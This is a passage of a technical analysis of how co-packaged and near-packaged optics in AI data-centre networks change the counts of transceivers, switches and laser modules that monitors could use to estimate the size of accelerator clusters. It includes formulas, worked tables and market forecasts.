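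Sales records for switch chips also would not show, on their own, whether a chip went into a pluggable or a co-packaged switch. Nvidia uses the Spectrum-6 chip in both. Broadcom leaves the assembly of finished switches to contract manufacturers, and the Japanese company NTT reportedly buys Broadcom's bare chips and adds optical engines from elsewhere.

### What the owner of a cluster still orders

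Nvidia sells each co-packaged Spectrum switch under one order number, with "Co-Packaged Optics" in the product description. The Q3450 also has a single order number. An owner who would have ordered a Q3400 and 72 transceivers, possibly from different sellers and in different months, now places one order with one company.

This is an improvement for a monitor who can see that order, because it gives the exact model, from which the monitor can tell the number of ports, the optical technology and the number of lasers. But separate transceivers also gave a monitor a second chance to detect smuggled switches. If the switches entered a country unseen, their transceivers might still appear in someone's customs data. The Q3450's switch-end optics are built into the switch, so they cross the border with it.

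Spending also moves from transceivers to the switch. Patel and colleagues estimate that generic transceivers to fill a Q3400 would cost about $72,000. They put the engines and lasers of a Q3450 at $35,000 to $40,000 before the switch maker adds its margin. They calculate that with a 60% margin, the buyer would pay between $80,000 and $90,000 for the engines. A customs analyst who tracked only the value of imports would see transceiver imports shrink and switches become more expensive, even though the size of the cluster had not changed.

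Nvidia still lists several parts of a Q3450 network under their own order numbers, including the ELS module, two kinds of transceiver and a 30-metre fibre cable. The switch ships with a rail kit, two ejector bars and a dust cap but no loose ELS modules, so the first 18 presumably arrive already installed.

| Part | How the cluster's owner gets it | Replacement on site |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | Inside the switch | None listed |
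| Optical engines | Inside the switch, in detachable sub-assemblies | Possible by design, but Nvidia lists no spares |
| Internal fibres | Inside the switch | Possible, but a technician has to open the chassis |
| ELS modules | 18 with the switch, spares separately | Yes, from the front |
| External fibre cables | Separately | Yes |
| Transceivers for other machines | Separately | Yes |

The table gives the owner's view. Further up the supply chain, the lasers, fibre assemblies and connectors are separate products that specialised companies deliver to the factories that assemble the switch. A monitor would therefore need records of those deliveries to count ELS modules, because the cluster's orders would include only the spares.

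Internal fibres are probably the least useful component to a monitor. Patel and colleagues explain that each has its own length and route through a cassette in the chassis, so a technician who replaces one must avoid disturbing the rest. Hardly anyone would order them except for repairs. The external cable for the Q3450 is no better a sign of co-packaged optics, because the same cable also connects ordinary transceivers. The Spectrum models use the MMC connector, which is smaller than the MPO connector on Nvidia's transceivers. An order for MMC cables might therefore be a sign of a co-packaged switch, although other equipment can use them too.

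### The server end of the link

A co-packaged switch does nothing to the network card at the other end of the cable. In the Q3450's parts list, Nvidia includes an 800G transceiver for the "compute side", where it plugs into the network card of a server. It also includes a 1.6T transceiver for links to switches that still have cages. How many transceivers a link needs now depends on the machines it joins:

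- A link between two co-packaged switches needs none.
- A link from a co-packaged switch to a server needs one 800G transceiver, at the server.
- A link from a co-packaged switch to a pluggable one needs a transceiver at the pluggable end, where a 1.6T module can serve two such links.

These mixed links work because both ends follow the same optical convention, with four fibres in each direction, light near 1310 nanometres and a reach of up to 500 metres. The transceiver works the same way whether the light comes from another transceiver or from an engine inside a switch.

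Nvidia's current systems follow this pattern. Its product page for co-packaged switches shows a Q3450 network whose GB300 racks connect through OSFP pluggable modules. Nvidia's manual for the Spectrum-6 switches also describes OSFP transceivers for the server side. It lists fully retimed and half-retimed types but no fully linear ones, so the transceiver that remains at the server probably still contains a DSP.

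A monitor who counts transceivers therefore loses sight of the links between switches first. Roughly one 800G module remains for each accelerator's connection to the back-end network. Counting these modules is in one respect a better measure than the old total, because the count doesn't change with the number of tiers. But they are also easier to miss among ordinary purchases because there are fewer of them.

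Nvidia's descriptions of the two transceivers include "CPO interoperable", which means only that the module can work with a co-packaged switch. Someone reading the phrase on an invoice could mistake it for evidence that the buyer has such switches.

### Near-packaged optics

Near-packaged optics (NPO) are a compromise between the pluggable module and the co-packaged engine. The engine sits close to the switch chip or accelerator but on its own substrate, the small board that carries a chip. A short copper path connects the engine to the switch chip or accelerator. Patel and colleagues' definition also places the engine in a socket, so that a technician can detach it. They point out that purists would call the Q3450 near-packaged because its sub-assemblies are detachable.

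Nubis, which the network equipment maker Ciena bought in October 2025, makes an engine of this kind. It measures 6 by 7 millimetres and handles 16 lanes of 100 gigabits per second in each direction. Thirty-six fibres run to it, four of them for laser light. Nubis has also announced a 6.4T module that snaps into a connector designed for copper cables, so a builder could buy one model of machine and decide later whether to fit it with copper or optics.

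A detachable optical engine is much easier to monitor than a soldered one because it has its own maker, model number and price, and somebody has to order replacements. After converting engines to lanes, a monitor could count them almost as if they were transceivers. But the company that builds the machines might place the orders, and the cluster's owner would then again appear in the records only as a buyer of finished equipment and spares.

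The label "near-packaged" doesn't guarantee a removable part. Lightmatter, an American maker of optical chips, has planned a near-packaged engine that manufacturers would solder to the machine's main board. Monitors could count these engines on their way to the board factory, but not once they were soldered on. The same is true of on-board optics, an older design that also places the engine on the main board. Patel and colleagues call that design the "worst of both worlds" because it is nearly as complex as co-packaging but saves less power.

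### Optics on the accelerator itself

Several companies want to put the optical engine into the accelerator's package. Their main target is the scale-up network, which copper now confines to a rack or two. Patel and colleagues expect this to become a much larger use of co-packaged optics than back-end switches.

In most designs, the engines sit beside the computing chips. Ayar Labs and the chip designer Alchip have presented a package in which eight engines surround two large computing chips and give them about 108 terabits per second in each direction, 15 times the scale-up bandwidth of an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator. Celestial AI offers an engine that carries 16 terabits per second, which Patel and colleagues think Amazon will use in its Trainium 4 accelerator. Broadcom has shown an experimental package with an engine of 6.4 terabits per second next to a logic chip and two stacks of memory.

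Lightmatter goes further and rests the accelerator on top of a large optical chip, a design it calls Passage. As *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* explains, a normal chip can send signals out only along its edges, where memory competes for the space. With optics underneath, signals can leave from anywhere on the chip's surface and travel less than a tenth of a millimetre to reach the optics. Lightmatter's researchers calculate that the larger scale-up networks this allows would train a very large model 2.7 times faster, though they are modelling their own product.

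In all these designs, the optics ship with the accelerator, so monitors can no longer use them as independent evidence of it. Suppose a broker smuggles 5,000 accelerators past every control. At present, the buyer also needs thousands of transceivers, which come from other companies by other routes. If the optics are in the accelerator's package, a monitor who misses the accelerators also misses the optics.

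The loss would be small at first. The scale-up network doesn't show up in optics purchases today, so putting optics on the accelerator would not reduce those purchases as long as the back-end network kept its transceivers. That could change once scale-up networks span many racks. The Lightmatter paper notes that a single layer of 512-port switches can join up to 512 accelerators at full bandwidth. A hidden cluster of that size might not need a back-end network, in which case its owner would have no reason to buy transceivers for one.

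Engine sales could still help check a chipmaker's declared output. If every accelerator of some type needs eight engines from an outside supplier, and the supplier delivers 800,000, the chipmaker should be able to account for about 100,000 accelerators. This check works only if the two companies keep separate records. It would be weaker where one manufacturer makes both parts, and TSMC is becoming the preferred manufacturer of optical engines as well as of leading AI chips.

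The lasers would mostly remain outside the package, for the same reasons as in a switch. One of Nvidia's ELS modules supplies light for 6.4 terabits per second, a little less than the scale-up bandwidth of one Blackwell accelerator. Each accelerator would therefore need slightly more than one module for its scale-up links, compared with an eighth of a module for an 800G port, and the switches at the other end would need the same number. Designs that send many wavelengths through one fibre use other kinds of laser, so the real number could be quite different. Server makers might also install the modules before delivery, in which case the owner would order only replacements.

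## One cluster counted under four network designs

The same 18,432 accelerators can need 46,080 optical modules or 18,432, and 384 switches or 108, depending on how their owner builds the network. A monitor who knows the design can calculate these numbers from the size of the cluster, or work out the size from purchases.

### Counting links, ports and modules

The example cluster has N accelerators, each with one 800G link to the back-end network. One link per accelerator is normal in Nvidia's systems. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes one back-end network card per GPU in both Nvidia's older eight-GPU servers and the 72-GPU racks that followed.

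In a full-bandwidth network, every switch below the top tier has as much capacity going up as coming in from below. The N links from the accelerators to the lowest switches therefore require another N links to the next tier, and so on to the top. A network of *L* tiers has *L* × N links, and each link has two ends:

link ends = 2*L* × N

N of these ends are at the accelerators' network cards, and all the others are at switches. With *k* ports per switch, this gives

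switch ports = (2*L* − 1) × N

switches = (2*L* − 1) × N / *k*

With an 800G module at each network card and two-port 1.6T modules at the switches, the number of modules is

modules = N + (2*L* − 1) × N / 2

This comes to 2.5 modules per accelerator with two tiers, 3.5 with three and 4.5 with four.

The formula assumes that every link is optical. In an ordinary data centre, the lowest switch sits in the same rack as its servers, and copper connects them. Nvidia explains that AI clusters move this switch to the end of the row, too far for copper. An owner who kept the lowest switches within copper's two-metre reach would need modules only for the links between tiers. A two-tier network would then need one module per accelerator instead of 2.5, which would cut module purchases by 60% without slowing the network. Keeping the switches that close would be awkward with racks as dense as Nvidia's.

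The formula also leaves out the front-end network, a separate, slower network that typically connects servers to storage and users. Patel and Nishball count 36 front-end network cards in a 72-GPU rack, half the number of back-end cards. Any optical modules for this network would add to the totals here.

### Checking the formula

For 18,432 accelerators and *L* = 2, the formula gives 18,432 modules at 800G and 27,648 at 1.6T, or 46,080 in total. These counts exactly match Patel and colleagues' two-tier cluster. The network needs 384 switches if each has 144 ports, as the Q3400 does.

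There is a complication, because two tiers of 144-port switches can join at most 2 × (144/2)², or 10,368, accelerators at full bandwidth. A builder could get past this limit in two ways:

- Split the ports. Patel and colleagues point out that halving the bandwidth of each port doubles the number of ports and so quadruples the limit, here to 41,472. Each accelerator would then have two 400G links, one into each of two parallel networks.
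- Build two separate networks of 9,216 accelerators each, and connect half the accelerators in every rack to one and half to the other. The copper scale-up network inside the rack would carry traffic between them.

The Q3450 probably can't use the first method. If Patel and colleagues are right about its layout, it already spreads each port's four lanes across its four chips, and each chip has only 144 lanes. In either case the number of parts stays the same, because the total bandwidth of the switch ports doesn't change.

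With a third network tier, the same 18,432 accelerators would need 64,512 modules and 640 switches. A monitor who found 46,080 modules but did not know the network's layout could infer either 18,432 accelerators on two tiers or about 13,200 on three.

Real networks can also have more ports than the formula requires. Eos, a supercomputer Nvidia built from an earlier generation of GPUs, has 608 switches with 64 ports each, and LightCounting estimates that its servers have another 5,120 ports. Two tiers of 64-port switches can serve only 2,048 server ports, so Eos needs three tiers, for which the formula gives 400 switches. Eos has 52% more than that. Nvidia may have wanted spare ports, room to grow or extra connections for storage.

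Eos uses modules that serve two ports each, so filling every port would take about 22,000 modules. A three-tier network with two-port modules at both ends of each link needs three modules per server port. A monitor who divided that total by three would infer about 7,300 server ports, 43% too many. But the owner might leave some spare ports empty, and then counting modules would be more accurate than counting switches.

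### The four designs side by side

The next table applies the formulas to the two-tier cluster of 18,432 accelerators. The pluggable designs use the Q3400, the 144-port co-packaged design uses the Q3450, and the 512-port design uses the SN6800. The table leaves out spare parts and assumes the modules at the servers keep their DSPs when the switches use co-packaged optics.

| Part | Retimed modules | Linear modules | Co-packaged, 144 ports | Co-packaged, 512 ports |
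|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800G modules at servers | 18,432 | 18,432 | 18,432 | 18,432 |
| 1.6T modules at switches | 27,648 | 27,648 | 0 | 0 |
| DSPs in modules | 46,080 | 0 | 18,432 | 18,432 |
| Switches | 384 | 384 | 384 | 108 |
| Optical engines in switches | 0 | 0 | 27,648 | 13,824 |
| ELS modules | 0 | 0 | 6,912 | 6,912 |
| Lasers in ELS modules | 0 | 0 | 55,296 | 55,296 |

Co-packaged switches cut the number of transceivers by 60%. In a three-tier network the cut would be 71%, from 64,512 to 18,432, because a larger share of the link ends is at switches. A monitor who assumed 2.5 modules per accelerator and found only the 18,432 modules at the servers would infer a cluster of about 7,400 accelerators.

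The Q3450 network has as many optical engines as the pluggable network has 1.6T modules, because each engine replaces one module. Each SN6800 engine has twice the capacity, so that network needs half as many.

The number of switches depends mainly on how many ports the manufacturer fits into one box. Moving from 144 ports to 512 reduces the number by 72%, so a monitor who expected 144-port switches would infer a cluster less than a third of its real size. The cluster would need 108 four-chip SN6800s or 432 single-chip SN6810s, with 432 Spectrum-6 chips either way. With the Q3450, it would contain 1,536 smaller chips. Counting chips instead of boxes therefore helps within one chip generation but not between generations.

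### If the server end also loses its module

The 18,432 modules at the servers remain only as long as the network cards have cages for them. If a manufacturer also mounted optical engines next to the network cards and supplied their light from the same kind of ELS module, all 73,728 link ends would draw light from ELS modules, and the back-end network would contain no transceivers. At eight ports per module, it would need 9,216 ELS modules with 73,728 lasers.

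The real number would probably be higher, because a server can't easily share a laser module with its neighbour. If each server held four accelerators, it would need its own ELS module and use only half of its light. The servers would then need 4,608 ELS modules instead of 2,304, raising the cluster's total to 11,520.

Patel and colleagues seem to assume something like this in their estimate of the power that co-packaged optics would save. In their model of a full changeover, each server still uses 1,000 watts for transceivers, but they attribute all of it to the front-end network and none to back-end modules at the servers. Nvidia's parts list for the Q3450 includes such modules, so the estimate probably overstates the savings for the switches now on sale.

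Copper could also eliminate these modules. Patel and colleagues explain that Broadcom's Humboldt, which is half electrical and half optical, could connect to nearby servers over copper and to the next tier through its optical ports. If the 18,432-accelerator cluster used such switches in its lower tier and fully optical ones above, with Nvidia's ratio of lasers to ports, it would need no transceivers and 4,608 ELS modules, fewer than any other co-packaged version of the cluster.

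### Why laser modules are a steadier measure than switches

At eight 800G ports per ELS module, the number of modules in Nvidia's co-packaged switches is

ELS modules = (2*L* − 1) × N / 8

The number of ports per switch, *k*, doesn't appear in this formula. A switch with more ports needs proportionally more light, so building the same network from fewer, larger switches leaves the total unchanged.

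Splitting ports doesn't change the total either. According to Nvidia, the SN6800 can work as 512 ports of 800G or 2,048 ports of 200G. It has 64 ELS modules in both cases, because the lasers supply lanes and the number of lanes is the same. The ELS count therefore follows the switch's total port bandwidth.

Bandwidth is still not the same as accelerators, because high port counts can remove a tier. With 100,000 accelerators, 144-port switches need three tiers, while 512-port switches need only two:

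| 100,000 accelerators | Switches | ELS modules | Modules at servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, 144 ports | 3,473 | 62,500 | 100,000 |
| Two tiers, 512 ports | 586 | 37,500 | 100,000 |

The number of switches falls by a factor of nearly six and the number of ELS modules by a factor of 1.7. The ELS count varies less, but a monitor using it would still misjudge the cluster by a factor of 1.7 if they assumed the wrong number of tiers. Owners also have a financial reason to remove a tier. Patel and colleagues estimate that replacing the transceivers of a three-tier network with co-packaged optics saves about 3% of the cluster's total cost, and that also going down to two tiers can raise the saving to 7%.

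A monitor who could count both ELS modules and the transceivers at the servers could work out the number of tiers. The ratio of ELS modules to server transceivers is (2*L* − 1)/8, which is 0.375 for two tiers and 0.625 for three. Records of 6,912 ELS modules and 18,432 new 800G transceivers would match a two-tier cluster of 18,432 accelerators. A ratio far from both values might mean that some purchases were missing from the records, or that the owner had bought many spares.

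The ELS formula covers only the back-end network. Co-packaged optics in the scale-up network would need far more light, because Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators have nine times as much bandwidth there. At that bandwidth, and with a single tier of scale-up switches, the 18,432 accelerators would need another 41,472 ELS modules, six times the back-end total. The two uses might also be hard to tell apart, because Nvidia is adopting the same optical hardware for its Quantum and Spectrum switches and for those of NVLink, its scale-up network, according to Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman*. A monitor would then need to know how many modules went into each type of switch.

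### Six transceivers per GPU

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that each GPU needs six transceivers, which together use 180 watts and cost $6,000, according to *Nvidia reveals plan to scale AI 'factories' with co-packaged optics*. That is much higher than the formula's 2.5 transceivers per accelerator for two tiers and 3.5 for three.

Most of the difference comes from how many ports share a module. If every link end has its own module, each accelerator needs 2*L* modules, or six in a three-tier network. Huang's figures work out to 30 watts and $1,000 per transceiver. Both are typical of a 1.6T module, which Patel and colleagues also price at $1,000. Huang's GPU therefore probably has a 1.6T link, with a 1.6T module at each end of every link. That would give it twice the network bandwidth of the 800G accelerator in the formula.

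Patel and colleagues' power estimate fits this explanation. They calculate that the transceivers of a three-tier network for 200,000 GB300 accelerators would draw 17 megawatts, or 85 watts per accelerator. That is a little under half of Huang's 180 watts.

Nvidia has also used the ratio of six transceivers per GPU in a scenario that seems to have slower modules. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* describes a data centre with 100,000 servers, 400,000 GPUs and 2.4 million transceivers. In a conference talk, *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*, Gilad Shainer (2025), who runs Nvidia's networking business, said the transceivers in an AI data centre with 100,000 servers use 40 megawatts. If both describe the same data centre, each transceiver uses about 17 watts, which is typical of an 800G module. The ratio of six would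 then hold at either speed, because it is the number of link ends per accelerator in a three-tier network.

Huang went on to say that a million GPUs would need six million transceivers. Three tiers of 144-port switches can connect at most 746,496 GPUs at full bandwidth, so his example requires switches with more ports if the network is to keep three tiers. A fourth tier would raise the ratio from six transceivers per GPU to eight. Nvidia says on its website that the number of transceivers grows faster than the number of GPUs at this scale. More precisely, it grows in proportion to the number of GPUs until the network needs another tier, which raises the number of transceivers per GPU.

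A monitor shouldn't use Huang's ratio without knowing how many ports each module serves. Dividing the two-tier cluster's 46,080 modules by six gives 7,680 accelerators, less than half the real number.

### Whether co-packaged switches need four times fewer lasers

Nvidia claims that its external laser modules cut the number of lasers in a data centre by a factor of four compared with older designs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* repeats the figure and attributes the saving to removing pluggable transceivers. If this were true of all transceivers, a monitor who counted lasers would have to expect far fewer for the same cluster.

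Shainer's talk shows which transceivers Nvidia had in mind. He compared a pluggable module that uses eight lasers per 1.6 terabits per second with a co-packaged engine that uses two. The module's lasers are electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs), which combine a laser and a modulator in one component. Each EML can encode data for only one lane, so eight lanes need eight EMLs. By Shainer's count, a Spectrum-6 switch replaces 64 transceivers. At eight lasers each, they would contain 512, while the SN6810's 16 ELS modules contain 128. The claim is correct against this baseline for the switch end of the link.

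But a pluggable module can use silicon photonics instead of EMLs, with modulators on a silicon chip and light from continuous-wave (CW) lasers, which shine steadily. One CW laser can supply several modulators. Marvell's *Silicon Photonics Comes of Age*, based on a 2024 talk, describes a 1.6T module that needs only two lasers because four lanes share each one. Nvidia's co-packaged engine also uses two lasers for 1.6T. Sun's *NVIDIA CPO*, a set of personal technical notes, attributes the saving in lasers to sharing them among lanes, which a manufacturer can do without removing the module.

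Marvell says an equivalent module with EMLs would need four of them, while Shainer counts eight. Shainer's number is more plausible because it matches Patel and colleagues' account of one EML per lane. If Marvell's number were right, even switching from EMLs to co-packaged optics would only halve the number of lasers.

Some silicon-photonics modules share their lasers less widely. Converge Digest reports that a 1.6T chip from OpenLight, which designs photonic chips, has four lasers for eight modulators. Tower Semiconductor (2025), which manufactures photonic chips, announced that a new production process had halved the number of lasers in modules from Innolight, the largest maker of fast transceivers. The process covers 1.6T modules and was already in production, but the announcement doesn't give either laser count. If Innolight went from four lasers to two, its modules now share lasers as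 widely as Nvidia's switches do.

Four lanes per laser is also common in optics that sit closer to the chip. Gazettabyte's *Ciena becomes a computer weaver* describes a newer Nubis engine in which four external lasers supply 16 lanes at 200 gigabits per second each. Other light sources could change this ratio, but for now it doesn't seem unique to Nvidia.

Shainer's baseline no longer describes most new 1.6T modules. In *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026), Cignal AI found that nearly all 1.6T modules then shipping used silicon photonics, and it expected shipments to exceed 10 million in 2026. EMLs remain important elsewhere; according to TrendForce (2026), they are particularly associated with Nvidia's designs, while other cloud companies are turning to CW lasers. A comparison with EMLs may therefore be fair for some of Nvidia's existing networks, but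 it exaggerates the saving for a customer who would otherwise buy current 1.6T modules.

Nvidia's claim is about the whole data centre, where the modules at the servers still have their own lasers. The next table counts all the lasers in the back-end network of the 18,432-accelerator cluster, which has 294,912 lanes, counting each lane once, at the sending end. It assumes that the modules at the servers share lasers in the same way as those at the switches. Linear and retimed modules need the same number of lasers, since the DSP does not affect the light source.

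| Lanes per laser in the pluggable modules | Lasers with pluggable switches | Lasers with co-packaged switches | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (EMLs) | 294,912 | 129,024 | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 147,456 | 92,160 | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 73,728 | 73,728 | None |

Even compared with EMLs, co-packaged switches reduce the network's lasers by a factor of only 2.3. The total would fall by the full factor of four, from 294,912 to 73,728, only if the servers also stopped using modules. Compared with modules that already share each laser among four lanes, co-packaged switches don't reduce the number of lasers. The switches' 55,296 lasers move from the transceivers to ELS modules, where a monitor would find them in groups of eight.

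## How far the new optics have spread and how a mixed market distorts the count

TrendForce's *NVIDIA Compute Architecture Paves the Way for Scale-Up Optical Interconnects* (2026) estimates that co-packaged optics make up only about 0.5% of the optical modules in AI data centres in 2026. Ignoring them would cause little error in a count of the whole market, but it could make the count for a single cluster badly wrong, because the cluster's owner may have bought only co-packaged switches.

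### Who has co-packaged switches

Lambda, an American cloud company, received some of the first Q3450 switches in June 2026. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda*, describes them as engineering samples. He also lists how many of them clusters of four sizes would need, and his figures agree well with the formula (2*L* − 1) × N / *k*. He gives 216 switches for 10,368 accelerators and 1,440 for 41,472, which match the formula exactly for two and three tiers respectively. For 4,608 accelerators he gives 100 switches, and the formula gives 96.

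By August, Nvidia's Spectrum-X Photonics switches were in full production. StorageReview names CoreWeave, Lambda, Oracle, Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and Nebius among the early users. Volumes may still be small. In July, TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026) described Nvidia as shipping to selected partners and Broadcom's shipments of Bailly as limited. TrendForce expects volumes to climb in 2027 and 2028, at a pace that depends on the yield of optical engines, the supply of silicon photonics chips and the capacity for advanced packaging, which AI chips also compete for.

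Even at 0.5% of this market, co-packaged optics are a lot of equipment. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* puts shipments of transceivers at 800G and above at nearly 63 million in 2026, up from 24 million in 2025. Half a percent of 63 million is about 315,000, which could equip the switches of about 11 clusters like the example, with its 18,432 accelerators and 27,648 modules at the switches. This is only approximate, because the estimates of co-packaged share and transceiver shipments don't cover quite the same market.

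Patel and colleagues judged in January that linear modules had not yet been widely adopted. Their adoption matters less for the count because it doesn't change the number of modules.

Sales of pluggable modules are growing fast. The research firm LightCounting expects Ethernet transceiver sales to rise 73% in 2026, according to C114通信网's *LightCounting：预计2026年以太网光模块市场增长73%* (2026). DIGITIMES's *CIOE 2026 reveals the harder race behind AI optical interconnects* (2026) reports that 800G and 1.6T modules still dominated the China International Optoelectronic Exposition in September, though near-packaged, co-packaged and XPO products had a larger presence than before.

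### What the large operators are choosing

Several of the biggest cloud companies prefer near-packaged optics (NPO) to co-packaged optics for now. In China, Alibaba and Tencent have made NPO central to their medium-term plans and promote open standards for it through the Open Data Center Committee, according to TrendForce's *Optical Interconnects Become Critical to AI Factory Expansion* (2026). Meta and Microsoft also put NPO first, and Amazon is working on it with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. NPO lets these companies buy from several makers and replace a failed part. Some smaller cloud companies lean towards Nvidia's co-packaged systems, which are easier to deploy because one vendor has integrated everything.

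Suppliers are preparing for both CPO and NPO. The laser maker Coherent has more than ten customer projects for each, according to Semiconductor Today's *Coherent launches PhotonLink integrated optics platform for AI infrastructure*. LightCounting found that the factories that make silicon photonics chips were busier with development work than ever, mostly for NPO.

Over the next few years, a large cluster in China is therefore more likely to contain pluggable modules or detachable engines than Nvidia's co-packaged switches. Huawei's CloudMatrix, which uses thousands of linear transceivers, is consistent with this. But Alibaba and Tencent are commercial operators, and the owner of a hidden cluster might care less than they do about having several suppliers, or might have to use whatever switches a smuggler can provide.

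Knowing the buyer isn't always enough to identify which design it uses. Microsoft is on Nvidia's list of early users, plans for NPO and has publicly backed XPO, the dense pluggable module, as DIGITIMES's *資料中心光通訊技術競爭日益激烈 2027年XPO量產商機有望後發先至* (2026) reports. Several suppliers expect to mass-produce XPO in 2027, and DIGITIMES thinks XPO could delay CPO's growth.

### How fast the share may grow

Cignal AI (2026) published its first CPO forecast in May, having waited because the technology had always seemed two to five years away. It expects more than 30 million co-packaged ports a year by 2030 and a minimal early effect on sales of pluggable modules. TrendForce's newest forecast is much steeper. EconoTimes' *CPO and NPO Optical-Engine Shipments Projected at 62.9 Million in 2028* reports that 62.9 million engines would be about 18 times the 2027 number, which implies roughly 3.5 million in 2027.

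| Forecast | What it counts | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, March 2026 | CPO share of optical modules in AI data centres | 0.5% in 2026 | about 35% by 2030 |
| Cignal AI, May 2026 | CPO ports per year | growth from 2027 | over 30 million by 2030 |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | CPO and NPO sales | about $100 million in 2025 | over $39 billion in 2030 |
| EconoTimes, on TrendForce's forecast | CPO and NPO engines per year | about 3.5 million in 2027 | 62.9 million in 2028 |

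A monitor can't take the co-packaged share of back-end networks from any of these forecasts, because much of the growth will come from scale-up networks. TrendForce's *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026) identifies scale-up networks as the main source of volume, ahead of co-packaged back-end switches. The co-packaged share of back-end networks could therefore stay well below the forecast totals.

Research firms also disagree about the recent past. Buckley (2026) reports in *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption* that LightCounting put 2025 sales of Ethernet optics for AI clusters at $16.5 billion. TechInsights' *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO)* gives $9.7 billion for the total transceiver market in the same year. The firms presumably define the market differently, and a monitor would have to know how before using either number.

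### Meta's reliability trial

The best public evidence on whether co-packaged switches last comes from Meta, which tested 15 Broadcom Bailly switches in a laboratory and presented the results at ECOC, a European optics conference, in 2025. Patel and colleagues describe the trial, in which Meta measured time in port-hours (one 400G port running for an hour). Each switch has 128 such ports, so the 15 switches together added 1,920 port-hours every hour.

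Meta's paper covers about 1.05 million port-hours, during which no link failed and the receivers could correct every error. Meta's talk at the conference extended the results to 15 million port-hours over about 325 days. The first 4 million port-hours had no uncorrectable errors. The mean time between failures was 2.6 million hours for the co-packaged ports, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for pluggable transceivers.

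The switches in the cluster of 18,432 accelerators have the equivalent of 110,592 ports at 400G. At 2.6 million hours between failures, one of them would fail about once a day. At 550,000 hours, Meta's global figure for one type of pluggable, one would fail about every five hours.

But the co-packaged figure is based on few failures, only about six if Meta calculated it by dividing 15 million port-hours by the number of failures. With so few, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 1.1 to 6.8 million hours if the failures were independent. Co-packaged ports were probably more reliable than pluggable ones in this trial, but how much more is uncertain.

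Patel and colleagues also object that temperatures may vary more in a working data centre than in a laboratory, and that dust could get inside the chassis. They add that the results may not carry over to the next generation, which will use DR optics instead of Bailly's FR. They cite a rate of only 0.06% for failures that a technician can't repair, but each of these would take out the whole switch, with its 64 ports of 800G. They want much larger field tests before buyers commit billions of dollars.

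Later evidence doesn't yet meet that request. TrendForce wrote in July that Bailly had completed deployment validation with Meta and other large operators, but gave no failure rates.

### Small savings and the worry about repair

Patel and colleagues expect large operators to adopt co-packaged back-end switches slowly, mainly because the savings are small compared with the cost of the whole cluster. In a three-tier network, co-packaged optics cut spending on transceivers by 86% but raise spending on switches by 81%, because of the switch maker's margin. The network costs 31% less overall, but it was only 15% of the cluster's cost, so the cluster becomes about 3% cheaper.

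The power saving shrinks in the same way. CPO lowers a three-tier network's power by 23% and the cluster's by 2%. If the larger switches also let the owner remove a tier, the savings are 48% and 4%. Linear modules cut network power by 16% without changing the switch design. With three tiers, CPO therefore saves 7 percentage points more network power than linear modules do, which is less than 1% of the cluster's power.

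In return, the CPO buyer accepts a switch that is harder to repair, since one failed engine could put the whole switch out of use. The buyer also loses bargaining power, because many companies make transceivers but few make switches. XPO avoids both problems by keeping the optics pluggable, and it also saves space. But DIGITIMES still regards CPO as the long-term answer because XPO doesn't overcome the physical limits on sending fast electrical signals across a board.

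In response to concerns about reliability, Nvidia claims that its switches run ten times longer between incidents and use five times less power. Meta's trial also found improvements in reliability and power, but smaller ones, with 2.6 to 5.2 times longer between failures and 2.8 times less power for the optics (5.4 watts per 800G instead of 15). Meta tested Broadcom's switch, so its results can't refute claims about Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues estimate that the optics in Nvidia's Q3450 use 4 to 5 watts per 800G, compared with 16 to 17 for a pluggable transceiver.

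Lambda's figures are for complete switches. A standard switch uses about 7 kilowatts and a Q3450 uses 3.95, a difference that would save 4.4 megawatts in a cluster of 41,472 accelerators. Patel and colleagues put total cluster power at roughly 2.2 kilowatts per accelerator, so the saving would be about 5% of the total. That is still a small share, but it is more than double their estimate for three tiers.

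The owner of a hidden cluster, though, may care more about needing 60% fewer transceivers than about saving a few percent on the price.

### What 46,080 modules could mean

Let *s* be the share of the back-end network's switch ports that are co-packaged. On two tiers, full co-packaging removes the 1.5 modules per accelerator at the switches and leaves the one at the server, so

modules per accelerator = 2.5 − 1.5*s*

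A monitor who finds 46,080 modules but doesn't know *s* can only estimate that the cluster has between 18,432 and 46,080 accelerators. Some values of *s* are more likely than others within one cluster, because an owner would probably choose one kind of switch for each tier, and the lower tier has two-thirds of the switch ports and the upper tier one-third.

| Co-packaged switches | *s* | Modules per accelerator | Accelerators if there are 46,080 modules |
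|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 | 18,432 |
| Upper tier only | 1/3 | 2 | 23,040 |
| Lower tier only | 2/3 | 1.5 | 30,720 |
| Both tiers | 1 | 1 | 46,080 |

The error grows faster as co-packaging spreads. Converting the upper tier adds 4,608 accelerators to the estimate if the lower tier is still pluggable, but 15,360 if the lower tier is already co-packaged. At TrendForce's 0.5% share for 2026, a monitor who assumed all switches were pluggable would undercount accelerators by only 0.3%. At 35%, if that share applied to back-end switch ports, the undercount would be 21%.

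With *L* tiers, the formula becomes (*L* + ½) − (*L* − ½)*s*. If the number of tiers is also unknown, the lower end of the range falls to 13,200 accelerators, the figure for a pluggable three-tier network. The upper end stays at 46,080 because the number of modules at the servers doesn't depend on the number of tiers.

Small errors in *s* matter more when a monitor searches a country's total purchases for a hidden cluster. Suppose the declared sites hold a million accelerators on two-tier networks. A monitor that assumes all their switches use pluggable modules would expect the sites to buy 2.5 million of them. If 1% of the switch ports are co-packaged, the sites need 15,000 fewer modules. A hidden cluster of 15,000 accelerators with co-packaged switches could use that same number, and the national total would still match the monitor's estimate.

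### What would narrow the range

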